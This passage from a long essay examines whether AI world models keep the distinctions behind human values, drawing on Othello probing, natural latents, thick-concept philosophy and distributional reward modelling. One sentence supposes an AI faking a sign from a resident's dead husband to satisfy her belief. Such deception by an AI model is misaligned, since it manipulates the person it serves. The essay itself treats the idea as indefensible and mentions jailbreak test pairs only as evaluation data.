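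There is good evidence that networks trained on Othello moves represent the board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue games with legal moves. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict what is on each square from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a game. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), these probes misclassified 1.7% of squares on the trained network, an average of about one per board, compared with 26.2% on a randomly initialised one.

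The successful probes were small neural networks, so a sceptic could suspect that they, not the network being probed, had worked out the board from the list of moves. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, did badly at first because they were trained to detect black and white discs. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes trained to detect "mine" and "yours" worked. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe succeeded even on a network with a single layer. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers described the distinction in the wrong variables.

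Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also edited the board inside the network by adding vectors to its activations, which let them accurately control its moves. So the network represents the board and uses it to choose legal moves.

This is consistent with the results of the inductive bias probe, because a network can use the board for one task and ignore much of it when it learns another. For example, an RNN can't look back at earlier moves, so it has to carry everything it needs forward in a summary of fixed size. If the summary held only the current legal moves, the network would soon name illegal ones, since later moves depend on the whole board. The RNN's success at naming legal moves shows that it keeps much more than that, even though it treats many different boards alike when it generalises on the labelling task.

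Vafa and colleagues' own transfer experiments support the same conclusion. They fine-tuned networks on three similar tasks, including judging which colour had more discs on the board. Networks already trained on moves beat untrained ones on all three tasks in all five architectures. On the disc-comparison task, the transformer's accuracy was 95.6% with that training and 75.4% without it. So training on moves made information about the board easier to use, although it lowered the distinguishing score.

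A successful probe, however, doesn't show that a network uses what the probe finds. Vafa and colleagues point out that researchers may be able to read several different descriptions of the state from the same activations, and probing doesn't identify which one the network relies on. In the Manhattan study, a linear probe recovered the current intersection 91% of the time from the model trained on shortest routes, but that model's distinction recall was only 0.20.

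### A rebuttal from physics

Another weakness of the inductive bias probe is that fine-tuning changes the network under study. The dispute about this concerns an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used software to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law.

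Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and argue that fine-tuning had destroyed the physics the network had learned. Their own method leaves the trained network unchanged and fits a linear readout to its activations. In tests on orbits and simulated fluids, it recovered quantities such as internal energy and the inverse-square form of gravity, with correlations above 0.90 in some cases. Methods that adapt the network could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. In the orbit experiment, the fine-tuned network had discarded quantities that change over time, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass.

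Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction, by teaching a network something it didn't contain before. In a simulation of a supernova, the original networks predicted poorly and the linear readout failed, but a fully fine-tuned network estimated the energy with an average error of about 18%. The difference between the methods is sometimes small. For a turbulent layer of gas, the best linear readout had a correlation of 0.83 and full fine-tuning had 0.81.

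Internò and colleagues make a strong case that a failed inductive bias probe doesn't prove that a distinction is absent. However, they didn't test Othello, and their readout shows only that information is present, so their results do little to weaken Vafa and colleagues' claim about how networks generalise. The readout also needs labelled examples, so researchers have to know which quantity they are looking for.

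Their theory bounds the error of a linear readout by a sum of terms that grow with the network's prediction error and with how sharply the quantity being read out curves as a function of the physical state. The quantities they study are all functions of the state that the network learns to predict. The bound doesn't cover a value distinction that isn't a function of the predicted variables, such as whether a resident is contented when the AI predicts only posture and agitation.

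### Distinctions that people draw

Othello boards and planetary orbits are convenient for experiments because they have exact states, but people don't care much about either. The evidence on distinctions people make in everyday life is less exact.

CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions, and many systems have used it to convert images into a form that a language model can process. Captions tend to describe what is in a picture and leave out details such as which way a dog is facing. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched for pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically, with a similarity above 0.95, but that a model trained on images alone encodes very differently, with a similarity below 0.6. They then wrote 300 simple questions about the differences they saw in 150 of these pairs.

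Human participants answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. The researchers gave an AI system credit for a pair only when it answered both questions correctly, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. All the systems except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%. The difficulties fell into nine groups, including direction, counting and viewpoint, and larger CLIP-type models with more training data improved on only two of them.

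These results fit the argument about training objectives, but they don't establish that the distinctions were absent. A similarity of 0.95 still leaves some difference between two encodings, which a better-trained language model might be able to use. Even so, the encoding seems to have been a large part of the problem, because two systems built on CLIP tended to fail on the same groups of questions as CLIP itself, with correlations above 0.7, and adding features from the second image model improved the answers. The researchers deliberately searched for failures, so the 150 pairs don't show how common such merges are. The systems they tested are also several generations old.

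In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 words in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, such as "robin" in the category "bird", and extracted their embeddings (numerical representations) from more than 40 openly available models. They clustered the embeddings and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layers, and every model beat chance.

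Within categories, the agreement was much weaker. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the embedding of "robin" was closer than that of "penguin" to the embedding of "bird". Across all the items, the correlation between such similarities and human ratings was 0.38 for BERT, an older model built for analysing text, and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The layers that separated the categories best tended to preserve typicality worst.

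Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress more aggressively than people do, and lose meaning as a result. They score a set of categories by adding the information needed to identify an item's category to the spread of the embeddings within each category. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters always score lower than the human categories. But the clustering method minimises this same spread, so the human categories would probably score worse whatever the embeddings were like. The weak correlations with typicality are more informative, though they concern one simple measure of similarity. A model could represent typicality in some other way, or answer questions about it correctly, so the study doesn't show that the distinction is absent.

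Unlike a fall predictor, a model trained on human writing also has an incentive to learn the distinctions people make. A care-home log might say that one resident chatted all through lunch and that another was drowsy after her tablets. A model that merged the two residents would predict the next sentence of the log badly, so the staff's distinction directly affects the training objective. Shani and colleagues found agreement on category boundaries, as this argument would lead one to expect.

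The argument is weaker for distinctions that people rarely write down, or that make little difference to the words they choose. A language model might also learn the distinction but not use it after designers fine-tune the model on fall records alone, just as the Othello networks kept more information about the board than they used on a new task. The designers would then need to find the distinction in the model and connect it to the AI's decisions. An AI that had learned only from posture sensors that give the same readings for both kinds of resident would not have learned the distinction at all, and would need new observations.

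## Which human distinctions an accurate model will keep

Some human distinctions are much more likely than others to be kept in an AI's model. Almost any AI that predicts how gases behave will need something equivalent to temperature, but an AI that predicts falls from posture sensors has little need to distinguish contented residents from sedated ones. The strongest general result on which distinctions are likely to be kept is Wentworth and Lorell's condition under which a concept in one agent's model has to be a function of the latent variables in another's.

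### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who explain the same observations with different latent variables. Alice can stand for a human and Bob for an AI. The observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as measurements from two places or two times. The result depends on two properties that a latent variable can have:

- It *mediates* between the parts if they are independent given its value. Someone who knows the value learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁.
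- It is *redundant* if each part alone is enough to determine it. For example, any small patch of a photographed bicycle may reveal the bicycle's colour.

A *natural latent* has both properties. The temperature of a gas that has settled down in a closed container is very nearly a natural latent. It is redundant because any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives almost the same temperature. It also mediates, because molecular motion is chaotic and so distant chunks have almost nothing in common except their temperature.

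Suppose Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to the observations, and each agent's latent variable mediates between the two parts. By the theorem, Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, Bob's variable never merges two values of Alice's, so a utility function that depends only on Alice's variable passes the factorisation test on Bob's model.

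To prove that naturalness is sufficient, suppose that one value of Bob's variable left open whether the gas was hot or cold by Alice's standards. Each part of the evidence determines Alice's variable, so given that value, X₁ would sometimes indicate "hot" and X₂ would sometimes indicate "cold". The parts are independent given Bob's variable, so sometimes X₁ would indicate "hot" while X₂ indicated "cold". This is impossible, because X₁ and X₂ always indicate the same temperature. Each value of Bob's variable therefore leaves only one possible value for Alice's.

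To see why Alice needs redundancy, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent variable. This is allowed, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. Alice's variable can then be a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determines it. Bob could also have used X₂, so X₂ alone has to determine it too.

Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also bound the error. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match, and knowing one leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other, which is the redundancy error. The mediation error is zero because the two batches are independent given the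 coin's bias. The bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

Training often pushes a network to merge states, and the same pressure should favor natural latents, because a natural latent contains the least information that any mediating variable can contain. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect systems that predict some observations from others through a narrow channel to represent natural latents. This is an intuition they haven't proved.

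### How a value distinction can fail the conditions

Suppose the evidence about the care home's calm residents has two parts, their posture readings and their medication charts. The chart always shows whether a resident is sedated, but contented and sedated residents produce the same posture readings. Posture alone therefore leaves the odds at 80 to 20, an uncertainty of 0.72 bits. Redundancy fails, and the bound allows an error of up to 1.44 bits. The bound guarantees nothing here, because the total uncertainty about whether a calm resident is contented or sedated is only 0.72 bits.

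In this example, an AI could predict posture and chart entries as accurately as the staff do without a latent variable for sedation. Among calm residents, posture and chart entries are independent, so there is no connection for a latent variable to explain. The distinction would remain only in the chart entries.

The result would be different if sedated residents always slurred their words and contented ones never did. Either the chart or speech alone would then reveal who is sedated, so any latent variable that explained the link between charts and speech would have to separate the two groups. Whether a concept is natural therefore depends on what evidence the agents share and how they divide it up. It can also change over time, since a new sedative that left speech clear would remove the redundancy.

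The requirement that the agents agree about the observations is also strict. They can disagree about other things, but they must assign the same probabilities to the two parts of the observations. The fall-predicting AI assigns no probabilities to speech or charts, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Agreement also fails when an AI predicts the shared evidence better than people do, which is often the reason for using one. This failure is less serious, because the sufficiency proof still works with the AI's probabilities if, under those probabilities, each part of the evidence would reveal the human concept.

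The AI's latent variables also have to account for the whole connection between the two parts. Good next-step predictions don't prove that they do, as the Manhattan experiments showed.

An accurate model is most likely to keep distinctions that show up in many separate pieces of evidence. A death, a broken hip or a burnt-down house does, because it affects so much of what happens next. But private grief may show only in what a person chooses to confide, and whether somebody signed a document freely may depend on one conversation that nobody recorded. People care about these differences too, but the theorem does not guarantee that an AI will keep them.

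### From no guarantee to a probability

A concept that isn't natural may still be translatable. The theorem shows only that some possible Bob would lack the concept, and the actual AI may not be like that Bob. The care-home AI with separate states for contented and sedated residents keeps that distinction, whether or not the distinction is redundant.

Wentworth and Lorell note that different minds seem to share many concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they had already narrowed down the possible meanings. Researchers have also found many interpretable features inside neural networks. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth gave about a 10–20% chance that human concepts basically fail to translate into an advanced AI's ontology. He considered this the main difference between his views and those of Eliezer Yudkowsky,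 a much more pessimistic AI researcher.

In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if an AI had a concept of electrons, because electrons help to predict the natural world. He expects less overlap between human and AI concepts that concern possible actions, and least between *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internal workings. For example, people find some things easy to understand because of how human minds work, and an AI may have no matching category. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective. Another commenter gave happiness, pain and delight as examples, which suggests that contentment is one too.

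A third commenter objected that to predict people, or anything people strongly influence, an AI has to model what goes on inside them. Since people act on their values, an efficient model of people would probably represent those values. This seems right for an AI with plenty of data about human behaviour. As the commenter acknowledged, the AI wouldn't necessarily share those values.

None of these estimates is based on measurement, but they suggest that a single probability that an AI will have "human concepts" is too crude. An AI could have nearly all of our physics concepts and few of the categories we use to judge how someone's life is going.

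### The argument that evaluative concepts are shapeless

Philosophers had a similar dispute long before anyone worried about the ontologies of neural networks. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell argued against *non-cognitivists*, who hold that moral statements express attitudes such as approval and do not describe moral facts. His target was their treatment of words such as "courageous" and "cruel", which seem to describe and evaluate at once. As Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, reconstructs it, the argument runs as follows:

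1. According to non-cognitivists, calling an act courageous combines noticing a descriptive feature of the act with having a favourable attitude to it.
2. If so, the descriptive feature alone settles which acts count as courageous.
3. An outsider could then learn to pick out courageous acts without understanding why the community admires them.
4. No outsider could do this.
5. The word therefore doesn't divide into a descriptive feature and an attitude.

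Croom defends the fourth premise with counterexamples. If courage is strength and determination in the face of conflict, then someone who slaps crying babies in a hospital to read in peace is courageous. A non-cognitivist could add that the determination must be appropriate, but deciding what is appropriate requires an evaluation.

This debate led to the claim that evaluative concepts are *shapeless*, meaning that the cases they group together have nothing descriptive in common. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while the pain of a spinal tap is not. It's hard to say what unites the cruel cases without using the word "cruel" or a near synonym.

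The argument supports only a weaker claim. Counterexamples to one description of courage don't show that every description fails. Väyrynen writes in *Shapelessness in Context* that nobody has given a direct argument for shapelessness, and that McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it. Väyrynen also distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, that no descriptive pattern is part of an evaluative word's meaning, from a strong version, that the things the word applies to have no descriptive pattern in common. An outsider's failure to learn a word from descriptions may support only the weak version. For instance, it could be true that all and only good things increase happiness, even if someone could understand the word "good" perfectly without knowing this.

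Even the strong version is compatible with *supervenience*, the principle that two situations can't differ in value without also differing descriptively. If supervenience holds, a model that kept every descriptive difference would pass the factorisation test for cruelty, because the function g would exist, though it might be an endless list of cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), philosophers on all sides agree that such lists aren't moral principles, because they are hugely disjunctive, contain irrelevant detail and explain nothing.

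No real AI keeps every descriptive difference, so shapelessness would matter for the models AIs actually have. A model that groups situations by descriptive similarity would often group cruel acts with harmless ones. For example, a carer might make the same joke, in the same tone, to a resident who enjoys being teased and to one who will lie awake over it.

### The reply that a learnable concept follows a pattern

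Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reject shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with how descriptive facts change moral judgements. Someone may judge an action wrong on hearing that it broke a promise, right on learning that it saved a life, and wrong again on learning that it caused many more deaths.

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out two arguments that Jackson, Pettit and Smith built on this dependence. One is that people have finite minds and see a finite number of examples, yet can apply "cruel" or "game" correctly to new cases, so they must have picked up something that the cases share. This could be very complicated, and it could be a disjunction. Perhaps no feature is common to all games, but every game has at least one of F₁, F₂ and F₃.

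The other argument is that words apply to things because of what those things are like. If cruel acts had no natural pattern, it would be incredible that people applied the word "cruel" so consistently. People who judge two cases differently also expect to have to explain why. For example, someone who defends abortion but opposes infanticide has to point to a relevant difference between them.

Tsu doubts that either argument succeeds. People consistently use the word "jade" for both jadeite and nephrite, two minerals with different structures and chemical compositions. "Jadeite or nephrite" is a disjunctive pattern, but one so trivial that no defender of shapelessness would deny it exists. If the pattern behind an evaluative concept were simple enough for people to learn, it would also be odd that nobody has managed to state it.

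Learners may not need a feature that all cases share. They could learn what typical cases look like, which would explain why people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they do a penguin. They could also learn defaults that have exceptions, such as that birds fly. Or the pattern may lie in people's responses rather than in the things they respond to. Tsu's example is an elderly man who dances in colourful clothes for his aged parents. Someone who grew up with the Chinese concept of filial piety sees the dance as an instance of it, but an outsider may see no connection with other acts of filial piety, however often he watches.

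These objections weaken the claim that all cruel acts must share a descriptive feature, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI couldn't learn the concept. Typical cases and defaults are also patterns, and a network can learn them from examples. If the pattern lies in people's responses, an AI can learn it by modelling the people. This suggests that an accurate model of both acts and people will contain much of what is needed to recognise cruelty, while an accurate model of the acts alone may not.

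Väyrynen argues that many non-evaluative concepts, including "painful", "horse" and the concepts biologists use for bodily structures, are just as hard to define in other terms as evaluative ones. If so, shapelessness gives no special reason to expect an AI that learns "horse" to fail with "cruel". But people agree more about horses than about cruelty, so examples of cruelty give a learner a noisier signal.

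Learning how people use a word doesn't guarantee using it correctly. Väyrynen points out that competent speakers can be wrong about what an evaluative word applies to. An AI that learned to predict their verdicts would repeat their errors, just as a human simulator does.

New situations are a further difficulty. Some philosophers argue that people can reliably make moral judgements in new circumstances only if a finite number of considerations combine in regular ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that moral skill might fail in completely unfamiliar circumstances. If the critics are right, a pattern learned from past judgements may not apply to the unfamiliar situations that a powerful AI could bring about.

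### Originals and copies

Suppose a woman has worn the same wedding ring for fifty years, and someone secretly swaps it for an atom-for-atom copy. If she found out, she would want the original back because of its connection to a past event, her wedding.

A model that represents only a ring's present state has to merge the original with an exact copy. More precise measurements would reveal no difference between them, and both will reflect light, scratch and melt in the same way. An AI that learned only to predict the ring's future would therefore have no reason to represent its past.

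Many more important distinctions also depend on history. An action can break a promise only if somebody made the promise earlier. *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky's Arbital essay on what should happen to values when a person's picture of the world changes, discusses a theory of private property in which ownership can pass only by consent, though objects don't carry tiny tags naming their owners. Two identical bicycles, one bought and one stolen, differ only in how their riders got them.

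The past usually leaves traces elsewhere. The original ring may be in a thief's pocket, and a jeweller may remember making the copy. So a model of the whole room or town might separate two situations that a model of the ring merges. According to Wentworth and Lorell, a trace is approximately a natural latent between the beginning and end of a long period if it almost certainly stays the same while the rest of the system's state becomes thoroughly mixed. A ring's engraving connects the ring at the wedding with the ring today in this way, and an accurate model of both would have to represent it. But a perfect copy has the same engraving, so the engraving can't show which ring is the original.

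In classical mechanics, a complete description of the present would determine the past, so the swap would always leave some difference. But after a few years, that difference might be slight changes in the motion of countless air molecules, which no AI could use.

The distinction still refers to a real difference, because one of the rings was at the wedding and the other wasn't. A model can represent this difference if its states include an object's history as well as its present condition. There may still be uncertainty about which ring the resident is wearing, but the model represents the two possibilities as separate states.

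The resident wants the ring itself rather than the belief that she has it, so she loses something in the swap even if she never finds out. By her standards, an AI that treats the two rings as the same is making a mistake.

### Ghosts

Some distinctions don't refer to anything that exists or ever existed. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose another resident keeps a chair free for her late husband's ghost and wants him to be content. If there are no ghosts, no past or present fact settles whether his ghost is content.

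Whether an AI merges anything here depends on what counts as a situation. The resident's model has one situation in which the ghost is content and another in which he is not, and the AI's model doesn't distinguish them. But if situations are ways the world could really be, and none of them contains a ghost, the AI has no pair to merge. The ghost then poses no problem for the factorisation test, because his contentment doesn't vary between situations.

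An accurate model would still keep the real differences connected with the belief, such as whether the chair is free or occupied and whether the resident feels at peace or distressed. These differences matter to her whatever anyone thinks about ghosts.

### What to do with an empty distinction

The simplest policy is to drop the distinction and give the ghost's contentment no weight. The rest of the resident's utility function doesn't depend on ghosts, so the AI can compute it using a model without them. On this view, the merge isn't an error and may even correct the resident's mistaken belief in ghosts.

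This policy can go too far. In an Arbital essay, Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They might conclude that warmth was never real and that they have nothing left to value. Yudkowsky thinks they should instead transfer the value to whatever warmth turned out to be made of, which he calls *rescuing the utility function*. Warm water is still warm after the discovery, and a warm summer is still better than a cold winter.

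Yudkowsky admits that consistency alone doesn't favour the rescue. An agent that stops caring about warmth is consistent, and so is one that cares about moving particles. He appeals instead to people who haven't yet decided what to do with their values. Few of them would choose to value nothing because nothing matched their original picture of the world.

If the rescue is right, an AI that represents the motion of particles but has no separate concept of warmth hasn't merged anything important, because warmth is a function of variables it already has. The merge is an error only if the AI lacks the variables that inherit the value. It isn't always obvious which variables those are. People who had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing would discover that the two are physically different. They might go on valuing both, or decide that they had only ever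 cared about one.

The ghost is a harder case than warmth because it turned out not to be made of anything. Yudkowsky discusses a similar case, in which people believe that the valuable thing about warmth is *caloric*, a fluid that doesn't exist. He recommends that they go back to the feelings they had before they adopted the theory and ask what those feelings are about in the real world, rather than look for the nearest thing to the fluid, which might be electricity.

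For the resident, this could mean returning to her love for her husband and her wish to keep faith with him. Her concern might then be whether she honours her promises to him, or whether the home respects what he wanted while he was alive. These facts lie in the past, so a model of present states alone would merge them. Reinterpretation can therefore turn a harmless merge into an error. It also depends heavily on the judgement of whoever does it, since the resident might reject this account of what she cares about.

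A third policy is to keep honouring the distinction because the resident holds it. Arbital's essay makes a related argument that people may not feel helped by an adviser who discards their moral theories and builds new ones from their raw emotions. But that argument covers only theories that don't rest on factual mistakes, so extending it to ghosts needs further justification. One possible justification is that the chair is hers to leave empty, whatever her reasons.

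To honour her belief, an AI would have to predict which actions she would think please her husband and which she would think offend him. Its model could omit the ghost's contentment without being wrong about her, but it could not merge these two kinds of action. But she wants her husband to actually be content, and an AI that aimed only to satisfy her belief could do so by faking a sign from him. Leaving the chair free because she asked is much easier to defend than deceiving her to keep her happy.

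All of these policies assume that somebody has correctly identified the distinction as empty. An AI can't conclude that a distinction is empty just because its own model lacks it. The fall-predicting AI has no variable for ghosts, but it has none for contentment either, so if it dropped every value it couldn't express, it would drop values about both.

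## How a missing distinction can be noticed

An AI whose world model merges two kinds of situation can only notice this through evidence from outside the model, either from people or from observations the model doesn't yet use. The model represents both kinds with the same state, so every calculation that starts from that state gives the same result for both.

All three responses need this evidence. Designers can't add a distinction until they know one is missing. An AI can't be uncertain about how a cell splits if it assumes the cell contains only one kind of situation. An AI that defers to humans has to know when to ask, unless it asks about everything. Inductive bias probes are of limited use here because they only test for distinctions researchers already have in mind.

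### Separating rater noise from hidden differences

Suppose nurses visit the calm residents and rate each one once on the staff's utility scale. They give 80% of the residents a 10 and 20% a −10, which matches the calm cell's mean of 6 and variance of 64. The AI describes all these residents as calm, so its description can't explain why the ratings differ.

The spread doesn't prove that the residents differ, though. They may all be in the same condition, with careless nurses who have a 20% chance of giving any resident a −10. With one rating per resident, the two explanations predict the same data.

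A second rating of each resident, from another nurse who hasn't seen the first, can tell them apart. The variance has two parts:

variance of ratings = variance between residents' average ratings + average variance among ratings of the same resident

The first part is the hidden difference and the second is rater noise. If the two nurses' errors are independent, the first part equals the covariance of the two ratings, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The table shows three explanations of the same 80/20 ratings.

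| Explanation | Variance between residents | Rater noise | Two ratings of one resident differ | Ratings of two residents differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All calm residents are alike | 0 | 64 | 32% | 32% |
| 87.5% are content, and nurses are right 90% of the time | 28 | 36 | 18% | 32% |
| 80% are content, and nurses are always right | 64 | 0 | 0% | 32% |

In the middle row, a contented resident gets 8 on average and a sedated one −8, so the variance between residents is 0.875 × 0.125 × 16² = 28. An observer can tell which explanation is right only from the column for two ratings of one resident. When the nurses are reliable, a few repeat ratings are enough. If all calm residents were alike, the two ratings would match in every one of twelve pairs only about 1% of the time.

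In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a matching result for data in which people choose between two options. In their setting, the question stays fixed and the hidden difference is between the people answering it, but the arithmetic is the same. If answers are coded as +1 and −1, two different people disagree more often than one person asked twice, and the gap between the two rates is exactly half the variance of the stable differences between people. On that scale, the middle row has a stable variance of 0.28, and half of that is 0.14, the gap between 32% and 18%.

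They also show how little single, anonymous answers reveal. If the answers divide evenly, everyone may be answering at random, half the people may firmly prefer each option, or people may have no preference and be guessing because the form requires a choice. If two such explanations predict the same answers, any test that uses only those answers is wrong at least half the time under one of them. Asking each person more than once reveals stable differences, and a "can't tell" option reveals forced guesses. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on synthetic data, but forced guesses are a realistic worry. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people's answers range from stable preferences to responses with no preference behind them, and the field doesn't yet have tools for telling where a given answer falls.

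Repeated ratings can also mislead. If both nurses heard the same false rumour about a resident, their errors will match and look like a real difference. Two accurate ratings will disagree and look like noise if a resident is content in the morning and sedated by the afternoon.

### Differences between the raters

Suppose instead that one nurse in five gives every calm resident a −10, because she distrusts quiet, and the others give every calm resident a 10. The ratings again divide 80/20. A nurse who rates the same resident twice always gives the same rating, which wrongly suggests that the residents differ. But two nurses picked at random from a large staff disagree about a resident 32% of the time, which is evidence that the residents are alike. Comparing one nurse's ratings of different residents shows that the difference is between the nurses, because those ratings always agree.

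Designers therefore need to record who rated whom and have several people rate each case. Otherwise, a disagreement between people can look just like a variable missing from the AI's model. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differing values as sources of disagreement that earlier researchers often dismissed as error.

A difference between raters can also be a missing variable itself. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students on low incomes. A system that learns from their feedback will mention the grant less, which greatly harms the poorer students who need it. The person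 giving the rating is also the person affected, so telling a poor student about the grant and telling a rich one are different situations. By contrast, a nurse's distrust of quiet is a fact about the nurse, and it would be a mistake to add it to the model of the resident. Repeated ratings can show that a difference is stable, but people still have to decide whether it is part of the situation being rated or only a fact about the rater.

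### Predicting a distribution of scores

Most datasets of human preferences rarely repeat a comparison. Many chatbot developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to score responses to predict these comparisons, and the chatbot learns to produce high-scoring responses. A standard reward model gives each response one score, so a response that divides people sharply may get the same score as one that everybody finds mediocre.

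Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean any information that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. The term covers value distinctions that the AI's description omits, as well as differences between raters, mixtures of rating criteria and random error.

Their method, *distributional preference learning*, predicts a range of possible scores for each response. One version predicts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a bell curve. Another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. Training adjusts the predictions to make the observed comparisons as likely as possible. For bell curves, the probability that people prefer response a to response b is

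P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Comparisons can reveal that a response's utility varies, because such a response wins in an unusual pattern. If raters always judged calm residents to be at 6, they would win every comparison with a case below 6 and lose every one with a case above it. If raters instead judged 80% of them to be at 10 and 20% at −10, they would win 80% of their comparisons with any case in between, whether that case is at −9 or 9.

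To measure how much of the variation the inputs explain, the researchers compute

r² = variance of the predicted means / (variance of the predicted means + average predicted variance)

The remainder, 1 − r², is attributed to hidden context. The care-home AI's cells accounted for a third of the variation in utility, so the best possible predictor using those cells would have an r² of one third.

In a toy test, the researchers numbered alternatives from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility was its number. At 0.8 and above, its utility was either zero or twice its number, depending on a hidden coin toss. The method correctly predicted a large variance for the alternatives that depended on the coin.

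They then used a public dataset of chatbot conversations from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. At first, a reward model could guess the criterion from the prompt, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. With the criterion hidden, r² was much lower for the combined data than for either criterion alone:

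| Training data | r², bell curves | r², ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The predicted spread was also useful for individual responses. The researchers collected 187 pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. Ranking responses by the predicted mean was worse, at 30.5% for bell curves and 32.1% for ten scores. But ranking by a score near the bottom of each predicted distribution reduced the error to 20.3% for bell curves and 13.4% for ten scores. Accuracy in picking the more helpful response to harmless prompts fell by at most two percentage points from the standard model's 68.2%. The method had apparently learned to predict a wide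 spread where the criteria conflict, without access to the labels showing which criterion applied.

This is good evidence that the method can detect a large hidden difference, but the researchers had planted the difference and knew what r² looked like without it. A designer with only the combined data would see 0.53 or 0.41 and have no baseline. The two versions of the method also give very different figures for the same helpfulness data, so the absolute value means little. Because r² counts random error as hidden context, a low value can't replace repeated ratings, but it is a reason to collect them.

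Comparisons also can't show how much a hidden difference matters. Raters would prefer a calm resident to an agitated one 80% of the time whether sedation had a utility of −10 or −1,000, but the average utility across calm residents would be 6 in the first case and −192 in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

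Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) have since built on the method in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged, so the predicted variances have no fixed scale, though r² is unaffected. To fix the scale, they label each response by whether its quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. For example, if 84% of judgements put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 5, the only bell curve that fits has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. They report better reward models on four datasets in which people's preferences diverge.

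A single bell curve still describes the calm cell badly because it peaks near 6, where there are no residents. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a reward model whose predicted distributions can have several peaks. Multiple peaks are more common for responses on which repeated human ratings disagree more. Two peaks suggest two kinds of case, though two groups of raters could also produce them.

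### Model splintering

A merge can also be noticed when the AI encounters new situations or starts to record new variables. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, uses the term *model splintering* for cases where features that occurred together in training no longer do, so that a goal based on the old model loses its clear meaning. In one of his examples, an AI learns to count objects that are all either smooth red cubes or furry blue eggs. It could be counting red things, smooth things or cubes, since the training data fit all three. A furry red cube would add to the counts of red things and cubes, but not to the count of smooth things.

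More formally, let R be a reward on the old model's states. Some states of a finer model correspond to old states, and q maps each of these to its old state. A reward R* on the finer model extends R if R*(s) = R(q(s)) for every state s that q maps. The reward splinters if two natural extensions disagree about situations that the old model didn't cover. Armstrong requires the extensions to be natural because otherwise one could count every red object except one, and almost any new model would splinter almost any reward. He suggests that natural extensions are simple ones, but leaves open how to measure simplicity.

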